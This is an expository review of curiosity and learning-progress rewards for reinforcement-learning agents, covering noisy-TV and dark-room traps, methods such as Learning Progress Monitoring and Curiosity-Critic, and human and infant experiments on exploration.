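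Hindsight can also remove the reward for things that the agent could have found out. Jarrett and colleagues note that faulty sensors and weak models look like randomness to an agent, and that z will absorb this apparent randomness as well. It can also absorb a hidden fact. The agent in the four-room world knows the rules and lacks only the hidden bit. When the agent sees a symbol in the clue room, z can record which symbol appeared, just as it records a static pattern, so the reconstruction is perfect. The agent therefore gets no reward in any of the four rooms, although its first look at the clue has an expected information gain of 0.531 bits.

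## Rewarding improvement in prediction

Every method that subtracts noise has to estimate how much of an error is noise, and it can misclassify errors that come from the agent's ignorance. Rewarding an agent for reducing its prediction error avoids the need for this estimate. The agent earns nothing from watching a screen of random static, where its error stays high, or from sitting in a dark room, where its error is already zero, so the same reward removes the incentive to stay in either place.

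Schmidhuber built an agent of this kind in 1991. He wanted it to waste no training time on parts of the world that its model already predicted well or was unlikely to predict better. One network predicted the environment's reactions. A second, the confidence network, predicted how large the first network's error would be. Both trained after every step, and the reward was the resulting drop in the predicted error. A rise gave a negative reward of the same size. In a world of 100 states that reacted partly at random, the model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

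Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, put the idea in terms of data compression. An agent that can predict its observations can also store them in fewer bits, by giving short codes to whatever it expects. Suppose the agent keeps its whole history h, and its compressor p needs C(p, h) bits to encode it. When learning replaces an old compressor with a new one, the reward is the number of bits saved:

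r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Both compressors have to encode the same history. Otherwise an agent that moved from a busy street to a quiet room would seem to have learned something. Schmidhuber called data interesting in proportion to the steepness of the learning curve. On this view, people are bored by a song they have just heard ten times in a row and by one whose rhythm and harmony are completely strange to them. A song with some new regularity that they can pick up quickly is more interesting. Schmidhuber found both the dark room and the white noise uninteresting because neither allows further compression.

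### Progress in the four rooms

In the four-room world, progress can mean the fall in the expected surprisal of the next observation. For the clue room, averaged over the symbols that the agent might see, the figures in bits are these:

| Visit | Expected surprisal before | Expected surprisal after | Progress | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.680 | 0.320 | 0.531 |
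| Second | 0.680 | 0.589 | 0.091 | 0.211 |
| Third | 0.589 | 0.529 | 0.061 | 0.120 |
| All visits together | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 1 |

The agent can't improve its predictions for the other three rooms, so its progress there is zero, and it goes to the clue room.

How long the agent stays depends on the symbols it sees. Suppose a bit of progress is worth 1 point, a meal is worth 0.01 points, and the agent looks one step ahead. After one symbol, it expects 0.091 bits of progress from a second look, so it looks again. If the second symbol matches the first, the agent is 98.8% sure of the hidden bit, expects only 0.004 bits from a third look, and goes to eat. If the second symbol contradicts the first, the agent is as unsure as it was at the start and again expects 0.320 bits from the next look.

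The contradictory symbol raises the expected surprisal from 0.680 bits to 1 bit, so this measure penalizes the agent by 0.320 bits, even though the agent's beliefs now fit the evidence better. Schmidhuber's rule of testing both models on the same data gives a more sensible result. Encoding the two symbols takes 2.760 bits with the old model and 2 bits with the new one, a saving of 0.760 bits.

### Measuring a small difference

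These figures are exact expectations, but most agents can only estimate them from the errors they happened to make. Even once the agent knows the hidden bit, the surprisal of a symbol has a standard deviation of 0.95 bits. To measure a fall of 0.091 bits with a standard error half that size, the agent would have to average nearly 900 visits before the fall and nearly 900 after it. Shorter windows give noisier estimates, which still come late. With windows of five visits, the agent gets its first estimate after the tenth visit, when almost nothing is left to learn, and the estimated fall averages 0.18 bits.

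*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (2020) also warns that a measured difference is a poor guide to true progress when the history has few samples. *World Discovery Models* (2019) describes methods that reward improvement as fundamentally harder to train than those that reward prediction error.

One way to cancel the luck of the draw is to test the old and new models on the same observation o:

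r = log₂ p_new(o) − log₂ p_old(o)

But the new model has just trained on o, so testing it on o overstates its improvement. On the first visit to the clue room, the reward is log₂(0.82/0.5) = 0.714 bits, although the information gain is only 0.531 bits. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* that this reward is on average at least as large as the information gain when each observation depends only on the agent's action and on fixed hidden facts. The excess shrinks as data accumulate, but so does the information gain.

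A screen of unfamiliar static shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose again that each of its 7,056 pixels behaves like a coin with its own unknown bias, and that a meal gives the agent as much reward as 0.01 bits.

| Reward | Value per pixel after n frames, in nats | Frames before the agent prefers the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 1/(2n) | About 500,000 |
| Test on the same observation | 1/n | About 1,000,000 |
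| Fall in expected surprisal | 1/(2n²) | About 700 |

An agent rewarded for the fall in its expected surprisal soon leaves the noisy TV, because estimating a bias even more precisely barely improves its prediction of the next frame.

If the step size is fixed and the reward tests the model on the same observation it just learned from, the agent stays stuck. When a model moves its prediction one tenth of the way towards each observation, its squared error on that observation drops to 0.9² = 81% of what it was. The reward is always the remaining 19%, so it ranks the rooms exactly as plain prediction error does. In the static room the agent would receive a reward of at least 0.14 on every visit.

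Forgetting also creates false progress. A neural network that trains on one room can lose what it learned in another. Suppose that every trip to the kitchen makes the agent forget the hidden bit. Its expected surprisal in the clue room rises back to 1 bit while it is away, but the agent is not penalized, because the reward covers only the room it is in. It then earns another 0.320 bits each time it goes back to the clue room.

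Elmoznino and colleagues avoid repeated training by using an in-context learner. This sequence model is trained beforehand on many environments and adapts to a new one from the observations so far, without changing its weights. To value an observation, they hide it from the model and add up how much worse the model predicts each later observation. In the clue room, the first symbol is worth 0.320 bits if one more visit follows, and its value rises toward the information gain of 0.531 bits as the number of later visits grows.

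An experiment tested both progress rewards in Mastermind, where the player guesses a secret colour code using feedback on each guess. In a noisy version, the game randomly replaced one colour wherever it appeared in a guess before working out the feedback. The agent didn't know which colour this was. An agent trained to seek surprisal ended up with a worse idea of the code than one that guessed at random, while both progress rewards still worked well. Without the noise, seeking surprisal was nearly as good as training on the task itself.

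The method is limited in environments where the next observation also depends on the current state, as it does for a robot or a player in a maze. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward computed from a finite number of the in-context learner's predictions can match the information gain in all such environments.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du's method, Learning Progress Monitoring, lost the least performance to noise in MountainCar. It tests the model on new observations and uses a second network to record how accurate the model used to be.

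1. The dynamics model f predicts the next observation from the current observation o and action a. The agent records ε, the logarithm of the mean squared error.
2. The error network g predicts the value of ε that the previous version of f would have had in the same situation.
3. The reward is the difference, r = g(o, a) − ε.
4. At regular intervals both networks retrain. The dynamics model uses the stored observations, and the error network uses a short queue of recent errors.

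On a noisy screen, g learns f's average log error. The current error is sometimes above this average and sometimes below it, so the reward averages zero once f stops improving. A simpler method is to keep a copy of the old model and test both versions on the new observation. Hou and colleagues prove that the resulting reward can be negative even when the agent has gained information, if the old model happened to predict that observation well.

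Hou and colleagues' main theorem assumes Gaussian noise and a likelihood that depends on the model only through its mean squared error. Under these assumptions, the reward is at least a constant times the information gain, and under a further condition one is zero exactly when the other is. This lower bound doesn't establish that the reward rises with information gain, although they call the reward a monotone indicator of it. A place with a higher reward could still offer less information. The theorem also averages the old error over all the models the agent previously considered possible, whereas the error network averages the recent errors of a single earlier model.

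Because the reward uses the logarithm of the error, halving the error earns the same reward whether it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 or from 0.0002 to 0.0001. A network in a dark room could therefore keep earning reward by making tiny improvements to its prediction of a blank wall. In the test with handwritten digits, however, the reward for an image that never changed soon fell to zero.

The comparisons covered six competing methods. Four were prediction error in inverse-model features, random network distillation, disagreement and variance subtraction. The other two reward an observation for being far from others by some measure. One of these, EDT, measures the distance in time to the nearest observation in memory.

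Learning Progress Monitoring visited an average of 1,434 of the 3D maze's 2,176 positions with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the random photographs, more than any other method in the comparison. Without noise, EDT visited slightly more, with 1,276 positions to about 1,269. In MountainCar without noise, both distance-based methods covered more of the state space than Learning Progress Monitoring. Its lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version could be chance, because its results had a standard deviation of 15 points.

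Hou and colleagues also tested their method on three Atari games, each with and without noise. It had the best score in four of the six cases. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown. In the ordinary version of Montezuma's Revenge, it began to score within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 40 million. The reward it gave the agent shrank as the agent became familiar with the first rooms, then jumped when the agent reached a part of the game it had never seen.

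### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang start from the problem of forgetting. Write e(k | θ_t) for the error that the model, as it stands at step t, makes on what the agent observed at step k. Their ideal reward is the improvement over everything the agent has observed so far:

r_t = Σ_{k ≤ t} [e(k | θ_t) − e(k | θ_{t+1})]

Forgetting an old room now reduces the agent's reward. But to compute this reward directly, the agent would have to run its model on its whole history at every step. Bhaskara and Wang noticed that almost all the terms cancel when the rewards are summed over T steps. For example, the observation from step 3 contributes e(3 | θ_3) − e(3 | θ_4), then e(3 | θ_4) − e(3 | θ_5), and so on, which leaves e(3 | θ_3) − e(3 | θ_{T+1}). Each observation therefore contributes the model's error at the time of the visit minus its remaining error on that observation after training. The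 cancellation is exact only if the agent values late rewards as much as early ones.

The agent doesn't know its final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. After each update of the model, the critic trains on the error that remains. The reward is

r = e(t | θ_t) − φ

where φ is the critic's estimate of the error floor for that situation. If φ is always zero, this is plain prediction error. If φ is the error after a single update, it is the reward that tests both models on the same observation. With surprisal as the error and the true noise as the floor, the reward for a visit to the clue room is on average the expected information gain.

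In the grid whose left half is learnable and whose right half is noise, each square shows 200 black or white pixels. The table gives the model's final error on the learnable half and the share of the last 5,000 steps (out of 35,000) that the agent spent there. All figures are averages of five runs.

| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Error minus the true floor | 1.74 | 95.3% |
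| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Same, with a separate estimate for each square | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Random network distillation on position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Improvement after one update | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Random network distillation on pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |

An agent rewarded for progress over a single update did worse than one that moved at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the noise in a single sample. Another likely cause is that testing a model on what it has just learned overstates its progress. Random movement also does well here because the grid has no walls and the agent starts next to the learnable half.

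Bhaskara and Wang attribute the visit-count agent's poor result to the time it wasted on noise. But that agent spent more of its late training in the learnable half than the random agent did, and its error was still more than twice as large. The order of visits may matter more than their number, because the model trained on one observation at a time and could lose accuracy on earlier squares. They have tested the method only on the grid.

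The critic came within 5% of the true noise level by step 400, long before the model had learned the left half. Bhaskara and Wang call the system self-correcting. Where the critic's estimate is too low, the reward stays high, so the agent keeps returning and the critic gets the data to correct its estimate. An estimate that is too high doesn't correct itself in this way, because the reward is zero and the agent has no reason to return.

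### Where progress misleads

Rewarding improvement can fail when something is slow to learn. Suppose again that the static room shows its patterns in a fixed order. The agent makes no progress until it begins to work out the order, so the critic learns to treat the whole error as irreducible. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, point out that neural networks often stop improving for a while and then improve abruptly, and that their error sometimes rises before it falls. A reward based on the change in error would be zero while the error is flat and negative while it rises, even though the agent should persist in both cases.

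They measure changes in the model's weights instead. Their reward is

r = (1/√d) Σ |gᵢ mᵢ / sᵢ|

where the sum runs over the network's d weights. Here gᵢ is the change that the current observation calls for in weight i, mᵢ is a running average of the changes that earlier observations called for, and sᵢ puts all the weights on a common scale. Noise calls for changes in ever-different directions, which cancel in the average, while a real regularity keeps pushing the same way.

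Blad and colleagues replaced the prediction error in inverse-model features with this reward in mazes made of a chain of rooms with closed doors. With six rooms, the agent using the new reward still reached the goal, while the agent rewarded for prediction error did hardly better than one with no curiosity. It spent much of its time turning on the spot, because it could never predict what a turn would bring into view. Blad and colleagues did not test their reward on a skill with a long early plateau. In their controlled experiments, it ranked the tasks in the same order as a simple difference in error, so its advantage for slow skills remains a conjecture.

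Rewarding progress does not favor useful knowledge over trivia either. In one of those experiments, each picture had a permanent but arbitrary label, so a cat might be labeled a dog. The network could learn the labels only by memorizing them, but the reward still drew the agent to them, starting with the ones the network could memorize fastest. Blad and colleagues regard this as a property of the goal, not a defect of their measure.

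The full measure of compression in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) handles one kind of trivia better. It counts the length of the compressor itself, so an agent gains nothing by copying a telephone directory into the compressor. But storing a fact that keeps recurring, such as the hidden bit in the clue room, does save bits, whether or not the fact is useful.

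An endless supply of small discoveries can therefore also trap an agent. Schmidhuber describes a world in which every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains white noise. The agent only has to learn to open the next red box. He presents this as a success, and the agent does avoid the noise, but if the red boxes never run out and eating brings no reward, it will never stop to eat. In his 2008 paper, he assumes that explaining the past better can only help with later tasks, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

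Rewarding improvement can also reward an agent for first making its predictions worse. Suppose the hidden bit is 1 and the agent first convinces itself, with 99% confidence, that it is 0. Its average surprisal in the clue room rises from 1 bit to 2.906 bits, then falls to 0.469 as it learns the truth. If losses count as much as gains, the total reward is still 0.531 bits. If the designer replaces negative rewards with zero, as Bhaskara and Wang did, the total is 2.437 bits. One of Schmidhuber's two designs from 1991 rewarded the size of the expected change in the model's predictions, whatever its direction. A reward that ignored the direction of the change in surprisal would give the agent 4.344 bits.

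Bhaskara and Wang's ideal reward has a similar weakness even without this change, because it rewards the agent for the model's error at the time of each visit. An agent that looked at the clue ten times with its learning switched off would receive 0.531 bits each time, or 5.31 bits in total, whereas an agent that learned promptly could expect at most 1 bit. The trained critic would limit this excess reward, because its estimate of the floor would rise while the model failed to improve.

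Most agents can't switch off their own learning, but between 1997 and 2002 Schmidhuber built a system in which some actions triggered learning, so the system could learn when to learn. Such an agent could discover that delaying learning brings more reward than learning immediately.

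## Comparing the objectives with human and animal behaviour

The dark-room objection assumes that real animals don't settle in unchanging surroundings. Designers of curious machines often assume that people soon lose interest in noise. Experiments support the first assumption fairly well, but whether people soon lose interest in noise depends on the kind of noise and on what they are looking for.

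### People with nothing to do

In the 1950s, Woodburn Heron and other psychologists at McGill University paid male students $20 a day to lie on a bed in a small, lit cubicle. Translucent goggles let in light but no shapes, gloves and cardboard cuffs dulled the sense of touch, and a steady hum covered most other sounds. The students could leave whenever they liked. Heron's *The Pathology of Boredom* (1957) reports that few lasted more than two or three days despite the good pay, and that some asked to hear a recording of an old stock-market report again and again. An agent that only minimized surprisal would have had no reason to leave the cubicle. The repeated requests don't fit information gain well either, since the students could learn very little from hearing the report again.

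*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) describes a shorter and more famous experiment from *Just think*, a 2014 paper by Timothy Wilson and colleagues. Fifty-five students rated several stimuli, including a mild electric shock, and 76% said they would pay not to feel the shock again. Each then spent 15 minutes alone with their thoughts and a button that gave the same shock. Twenty-five (45%) pressed it, most only once or twice, although two people gave themselves 119 and 190 shocks. Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people find it so unpleasant to be alone with their thoughts that even a shock is a welcome distraction.

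Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, objected that 57% of participants never pressed the button and only 17% took more than two shocks. These figures seem to cover only the 42 students who would have paid to avoid the shock. A shock lasts a second or two, so nearly everyone spent nearly all the time thinking. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that they too had expected people to enjoy thinking, but that participants didn't enjoy it much even with time to choose their topics.

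Eder and colleagues ran four further experiments, adjusting the shock until each person found it slightly painful. The waiting period was 15 minutes in the first three experiments and 6 minutes in the last.

| Experiment | Buttons | People analysed | Share who shocked themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Familiar, weaker, stronger or random shock | 70 | 88.6% |
| 2 | The same, after trying each button | 59 | 79.7% |
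| 3 | No shock, weak, medium or strong, after trying each | 34 | 88.2% |
| 4 | Familiar shock only | 91 | 59.3% |

In the third experiment, participants pressed buttons other than the harmless one, which suggests that they wanted more than a distraction from thinking. In the fourth, prompting some participants to think pleasant thoughts and others unpleasant ones made no significant difference to how many shocked themselves. Eder and colleagues concluded that many people were curious about the shocks.

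Curiosity about the shocks differs from a preference for surprise. A surprise-seeker should have preferred the random button, since it was the only one whose effect stayed unpredictable, but in the first experiment the median participant pressed it twice and the weak and familiar buttons three times each. In the last two experiments, people pressed most often in the first few minutes, as one would expect if they soon had nothing left to learn from the buttons. Even so, the median participant in the third experiment pressed buttons 42.5 times, which is a lot for someone who had already tried all four.

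The evidence that trying the buttons beforehand satisfied people's curiosity is also weak. Eder and colleagues report a p-value of 0.026 for the drop from 88.6% to 79.7%, but this matches a calculation that treats the 88.6% as exact. Treating both percentages as sample estimates gives a p-value of about 0.13. The median number of shocks rose from 10 to 22.

### Animals that live in the dark

Some animals do live in dark, stable places, as Friston acknowledges in his reply to the objection. Naked mole-rats spend nearly all their lives in burrows, and blind cave fish live without light, but neither animal keeps still. Mole-rats dig long tunnels in search of roots and tubers, and a cave fish in an unfamiliar tank swims faster at first, then slows down as it learns its surroundings. These animals show that a species can be adapted to darkness, but not that any animal seeks the least possible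 stimulation.

An adult tapeworm stays attached to the wall of a warm, dark gut and absorbs food through its skin, much as if it lived in Sun and Firestone's Homeostatic Room. A surprise-minimizing agent may therefore be a fair model of some animals but a poor model of those that have to look for food.

### Infants who look away

Because babies can't report what interests them, researchers record when they look away. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants aged seven to nine months a series of animated boxes that opened and closed repeatedly. The probability that a box revealed an object when it opened ranged from 0 to 1 across the displays. Each display ran until the infant looked away for one second.

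Kidd and colleagues calculated the surprisal of each event for an ideal learner that counts what it has seen, starting from a count of 1 for each outcome. After ten appearances in a row, another appearance has a surprisal of 0.13 bits and an empty box has 3.6 bits. Infants were least likely to look away when an event had a surprisal of about 1.25 bits, which is a probability of 0.42, and looked away more often when it was much more or much less surprising. This effect was small (p = 0.049), but it was larger in a second experiment, in which 30 infants watched three boxes at once.

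The first experiment doesn't show that infants are immune to noisy TVs. A single box has only two outcomes, so even the most random display averages 1 bit per event, close to the level that infants liked best. The very surprising events came mostly from displays that were otherwise predictable, such as a box that was empty after an object had appeared in it many times.

A preference for medium surprisal would not protect an agent from noise either. Suppose an agent in the four-room world wants each observation to be as close as possible to 1.25 bits. It goes first to the clue room, where either symbol has a surprisal of 1 bit. A second look at the clue would miss the target by 1.01 bits on average, a blank by 1.25 and a static pattern by only 0.75, so the agent moves to the static room and stays there. It would avoid a screen with 16 patterns, at 4 bits each, but it would prefer a screen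 with two patterns to one with four, because each pattern would miss the target by only 0.25 bits.

*The Goldilocks Effect in Infant Auditory Attention* later reported the same preference for sounds, and Wu and colleagues (2022) reported it for monkeys in *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*. But the pattern isn't universal. *How infant-directed actions enhance infants' attention, learning, and exploration* cites an experiment by Addyman and Mareschal in which infants looked longer the more complex the sequences were.

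In 2020, Francesco Poli and colleagues tested whether surprise or learning guides infants' attention. De Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025) added more infants in *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*. They tested 90 eight-month-olds and included 60 in the final sample. In each sequence, a shape appeared in the centre of a screen and then in one of its four quarters. The chance of it appearing in the most likely quarter was 100%, 80% or 60%.

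De Boer and colleagues measured the information gain of each event as the divergence between an ideal learner's new and old predictions of where the shape would appear. Suppose the learner initially gives each quarter a 25% probability and, after the shape appears in one of them, gives that quarter 40% and the others 20% each. The event has a surprisal of 2 bits but an information gain of only 0.078 bits.

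Infants looked longer when an event had higher information gain (p = 0.002), whereas surprisal had no significant effect (p = 0.37). This is good evidence against a simple attraction to surprise. But infants also looked longer when a sequence was less predictable overall, even after the analysis controlled for information gain, and an attraction to noise would have the same effect. None of the sequences was completely random, so the experiment can't show whether infants would eventually have looked away from a completely random one.

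Studies of older children provide similar evidence. *Seeing the Error in My "Bayes"* measured how much children's pupils widened after the children made a prediction and saw the outcome. Pupils widened more when the children's beliefs changed more, which supports the divergence account over surprisal. However, a pupil's response does not show what a child would choose to look at next.

Following information may not always help infants learn. De Boer and colleagues tested the same children's IQ at three and a half. Their preregistered straight-line model showed no link between IQ and how closely an infant's looking had followed information gain. A flexible curve did show a link, mainly among the most curious third. *No Evidence for Curiosity-Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants' Novel Word Learning* (2025) reports no benefit for word learning when infants could choose with their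 gaze what to learn about.

### Adults with an unlearnable option

Researchers can let adults choose among activities, one of which is pure noise. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) had 382 people guess which of two foods various cartoon monsters liked. In three of the four families of monsters, the monsters' appearance determined their taste by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the computer chose the preferred food at random each time. After 15 compulsory guesses for each family, participants made 250 more, choosing the family each time.

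Half the participants, roughly, could play as they liked. The experimenters asked the others to learn as much as possible about all four families and warned them of a test. The groups divided their guesses like this:

| Family | No goal | Told to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 33.0% | 20.6% |
| Second easiest | 21.4% | 19.3% |
| Hardest learnable | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Random | 23.4% | 36.9% |

People who could play as they liked spent about a quarter of their guesses on the random family, as they would have if they had chosen among the four families by chance. Those who wanted to learn spent about 92 of their 250 guesses on it. They expected a test on all four families and couldn't know in advance that one had no rule, so their choice is understandable. A goal can therefore lead people to choose noise more often than they otherwise would.

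Ten and colleagues then modelled each person's choices with a score for each family:

U = w₁ × (recent success rate) + w₂ × (recent progress)

The success rate was calculated from the last 15 guesses for each family, and progress was the difference between the earlier and later parts of those guesses. For more than 70% of participants, the full formula described their choices better than success or progress alone. People who mainly followed progress spent less time on the random family than those who mainly sought low success rates, and they were more likely to master all three learnable families (64% against 35%).

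This is weaker support for progress-seeking than it first appears. The average weight on progress was only 0.08 in the group without a goal and 0.06 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 in both. Many participants must have had negative weights, and so tended to leave a family when they were improving at it. The measure of progress is also noisy. Someone guessing at random gets half the answers right on average, but with only seven or eight guesses in each part, their measured progress has a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points.

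*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) gives clearer evidence. Its participants explored environments with sequences that they could learn despite some noise. They were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making more progress there. When they moved on, their choice of the next one depended on both how much progress they expected to make and how new it looked.

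### A noisy TV for people

The most direct test is *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, in which Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a noisy TV into a search for money. Participants saw one image at a time and clicked one of three discs below it to move to another. There were 61 images in all:

- Six images formed a path. On each of them, one disc led towards the goals and another led to a trap.
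- Two images were traps, from which the only way out led to the start of the path.
- Fifty images made up the random part. A disc on the fourth image of the path led to one of them at random. From there, one disc always led back to the path, and the other two jumped to another random image.
- Three images were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs.

Participants had to find a goal five times. They knew that three goals existed, but not that the path would lead to the same one practically every time. The chance of reaching another was about one in a hundred million. The goal on the path was worth 2 francs for 21 of the 57 people analysed, 3 francs for 19, and 4 francs for 17.

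During the first search, people learned to avoid the traps but spent more and more time in the random part. Afterwards, those who had found the 2-franc goal searched the longest and spent the most time among the random images. Their searches got no shorter between the second and fifth episodes. Some people who had found the 4-franc goal, the best reward, also kept going back to the random part.

At the end, participants drew a map of the images, and 30 of the 57 correctly drew the whole path from the traps to the last image before the goals, so they weren't simply lost. The 2-franc group had good reason to keep looking, since they knew that better goals existed, but Modirshanechi and colleagues argue that they explored the random part too much. The 4-franc group gives cleaner evidence of a trap, but it was small and showed a weaker effect. Modirshanechi and colleagues also excluded four people,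 three of them in the 4-franc group, as inattentive because they took over three times their group's average number of actions. Some of them may have been stuck instead, so the experiment may have missed the worst cases.

They fitted four models of a learning agent to the participants' choices to find out what attracted people to the random part. All four sought money in the same way, and three added an intrinsic reward. The surprise-seeker's reward was the surprisal of an image given the previous image and the disc clicked. The novelty-seeker's reward was −log p(s), where p(s) is how often the agent has seen image s, however it got there. The third model's reward was information gain. The fourth had no intrinsic reward but began with optimistic estimates of how much money its actions would bring.

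Suppose that an agent has learned everything about the network and spends half its time in the random part. Its rewards in bits would then be roughly these:

| Reward | Arriving at a random image | Arriving at one of the eight path and trap images |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 5.6 | 0 |
| Novelty | 6.6 | 4 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0 |

The novelty figures assume that the agent sees the images within each part equally often. Each random image then makes up only 1% of what it sees, so it stays fairly novel. Novelty evens out only when the agent sees all 58 images equally often, which requires it to spend 86% of its time in the random part. Random network distillation has a similar weakness when a screen can show many different frames.

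Novelty-seeking described the participants best, overall and within each of the three groups, and information gain came second. Modirshanechi and colleagues tested each model on people whose choices they had not used to fit it. The novelty-seeking model predicted more than 40% of individual choices in the first episode and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% by chance. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) had earlier found, in *Novelty is not surprise*, that novelty drove people's exploration before their first reward, while surprise made them learn faster.

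Modirshanechi and colleagues warn that their model, with 27 adjustable parameters, may summarize what people do without describing how they think. People's persistent searching is also weaker evidence against information gain than the table suggests. The random part has 101 discs with random outcomes. An agent that learned about each disc separately would have nearly 5,000 unknown probabilities to estimate, far more than anyone could manage in one session, so it would keep gaining information throughout. Only an agent that realized all the jumps followed the same rule would soon lose interest. The case for novelty therefore depends on how well the models fit, not on people's continued returns.

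These results seem to contradict the common belief that people don't get stuck on noisy TVs. Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that their participants were choosing to see new images, as with Burda and colleagues' remote control, rather than passively watching static. The researchers compare this to endless scrolling on social media.

### Which objectives the experiments can separate

Adults responded differently to noise in the two experiments, perhaps because the noise was of different kinds. The monsters in the random family soon became familiar, and only their taste in food stayed unpredictable. People without a goal showed no special interest in them. The random part of the image network kept producing pictures that people had rarely seen, and people were drawn to it. A surprise-seeker should have favoured the noise in both experiments, but a novelty-seeker only in the second. This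 counts against surprise as the explanation for what people did, although the tasks also differed in other ways, such as the chance of winning money.

Learning progress is much harder to separate from information gain. The infant studies measured how much an event changes the learner's predictions. The average of this change over the possible events equals the fall in expected surprisal, which counted as progress in the four-room world. In the clue room, this average was smaller than the information gain about the hidden bit. Modirshanechi and colleagues also compared old and new predictions, and they expect their conclusions to hold for measures of progress and disagreement. The infants' attention is therefore at least as good evidence for progress as for information gain in the stricter sense.

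Researchers also disagree about how to measure progress. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue that a fall in performance should count as much as a rise, and that new experiments are needed to distinguish between versions of the measure. In the monster task, this change would make the random family look more attractive, because lucky and unlucky streaks would no longer cancel out. Someone guessing at random would show about 20 percentage points of "progress" on average.

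A task like the clue room could help test whether people seek information gain or progress. Suppose that someone sees the symbol for 1 and then the symbol for 0. As in the four-room world, the contradictory symbol gives them an information gain of 0.737 bits but negative progress. A person who repeats whatever has just been rewarding would look again if the reward were information gain, and would leave if it were progress. A person who plans ahead would look again in either case, because the expected reward for the next symbol is positive under both objectives. The experimenters would therefore also have to find out how far ahead each participant was planning.

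## Checking a finished objective against both traps

A designer can predict much of an agent's behaviour before training it by working out how much reward the objective gives in a few simple cases. Five cases cover most of the failures in the earlier experiments: an unchanging place, noise that the agent already understands, noise that it can switch on, useless facts, and a world in which it has nothing left to learn. The unchanging place comes first because an agent that never leaves the dark room also never watches static, so it would pass every noise test even with no defence against noise.

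### Five tests

The objective fails the first check if staying in an unchanging room scores at least as well as anything else the agent could do. During training, a trapped agent visits fewer and fewer rooms per episode, but its position alone may not reveal the problem. Fickinger and colleagues built mazes in which some rooms were empty and others had lights that changed colour at random, and the agent saw only the 5-by-5 area around it. Their surprise-minimizing agents stayed in empty rooms or turned to face a wall. Facing a wall can give an agent the unchanging view of a dark room even if it hasn't moved to one, so the designer should record what the agent sees as well as where it is.

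Noise that the agent already understands should give it no extra reward. To check this, the designer gives the agent the correct probabilities for the static, or trains its model on recorded static until the model stops improving, and then plots the reward per visit. If the reward levels off above the dark room's, the agent will keep returning and spend a growing share of its time near the screen. Unfamiliar static is a poor choice for this test because an agent can have good reason to watch it for a while. The designer should also test brighter screens and screens with more patterns, since some defences work only when the noise is dim or the patterns are few.

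To test whether agents get stuck on noise they can trigger themselves, the designer adds a button that changes the picture on a screen at random, and trains other agents with a button that does nothing. If agents press the working button more often, the picture attracts them. A second version of the screen should show an endless series of new images. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) warns that such a screen could keep an agent watching forever, even if its reward gave it no reason to watch a screen that flipped between a few preset images.

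Useless facts are harder to judge. The hidden bit in the four-room world has nothing to do with food, but a reward for learning has to give some reward for discovering it, because an agent new to the world can't know which facts will matter. The designer needs to find out whether the total reward from such facts has a limit. It does for a single clue room, but not for an endless supply of small discoveries, like Schmidhuber's red boxes. The agent's model then keeps improving while the agent goes without food, so a graph of the model's error looks good. The warning sign is a task score that stays flat while that error falls.

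The last test is to keep training after the agent's best result. In Furutanpey and Dustdar's small maze, the two novelty-seeking agents reached the exit every time at their best. But every agent without a task reward did much worse later in training. Furutanpey and Dustdar's own agent, PRIME, fell from 79% at its best to 4% at the end, while the agent trained on the task still reached the exit every time in 14 of 15 runs. A table of best scores would not show this drop. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected it because nothing in the maze was new any more. They suggest saving the agent at its peak and training it on a task from there.

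### When nothing is left to learn

The four-room world shows what such an agent is left with. Once it knows the hidden bit, its rewards per visit are these:

| Reward | Dark room | Static room | Clue room | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain minus half the noise | 0 | −1 | −0.234 | 0 |
| Information gain plus 0.01 per meal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

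If the objective is information gain alone, the dark room and the static room score exactly zero on every visit, so the agent never has a reason to prefer one to the other. The clue room always scores slightly above zero, but once the symbols for one value outnumber the others by ten, another look yields less than a billionth of a bit, and rounding errors could determine where the agent goes.

A very small preference for food is enough to make the agent stop looking at the clue and eat. If each meal gives 0.01 points, the agent keeps looking while one value leads by two symbols, because the expected information gain from another look is 0.030 bits. When the lead reaches three, the expected gain falls to 0.0035 bits and the agent goes to eat, with a 1 in 730 chance of being wrong about the bit. Information gain keeps the agent out of both traps while there is something to learn, but after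 that the agent needs a preference or a task to stay out of them.

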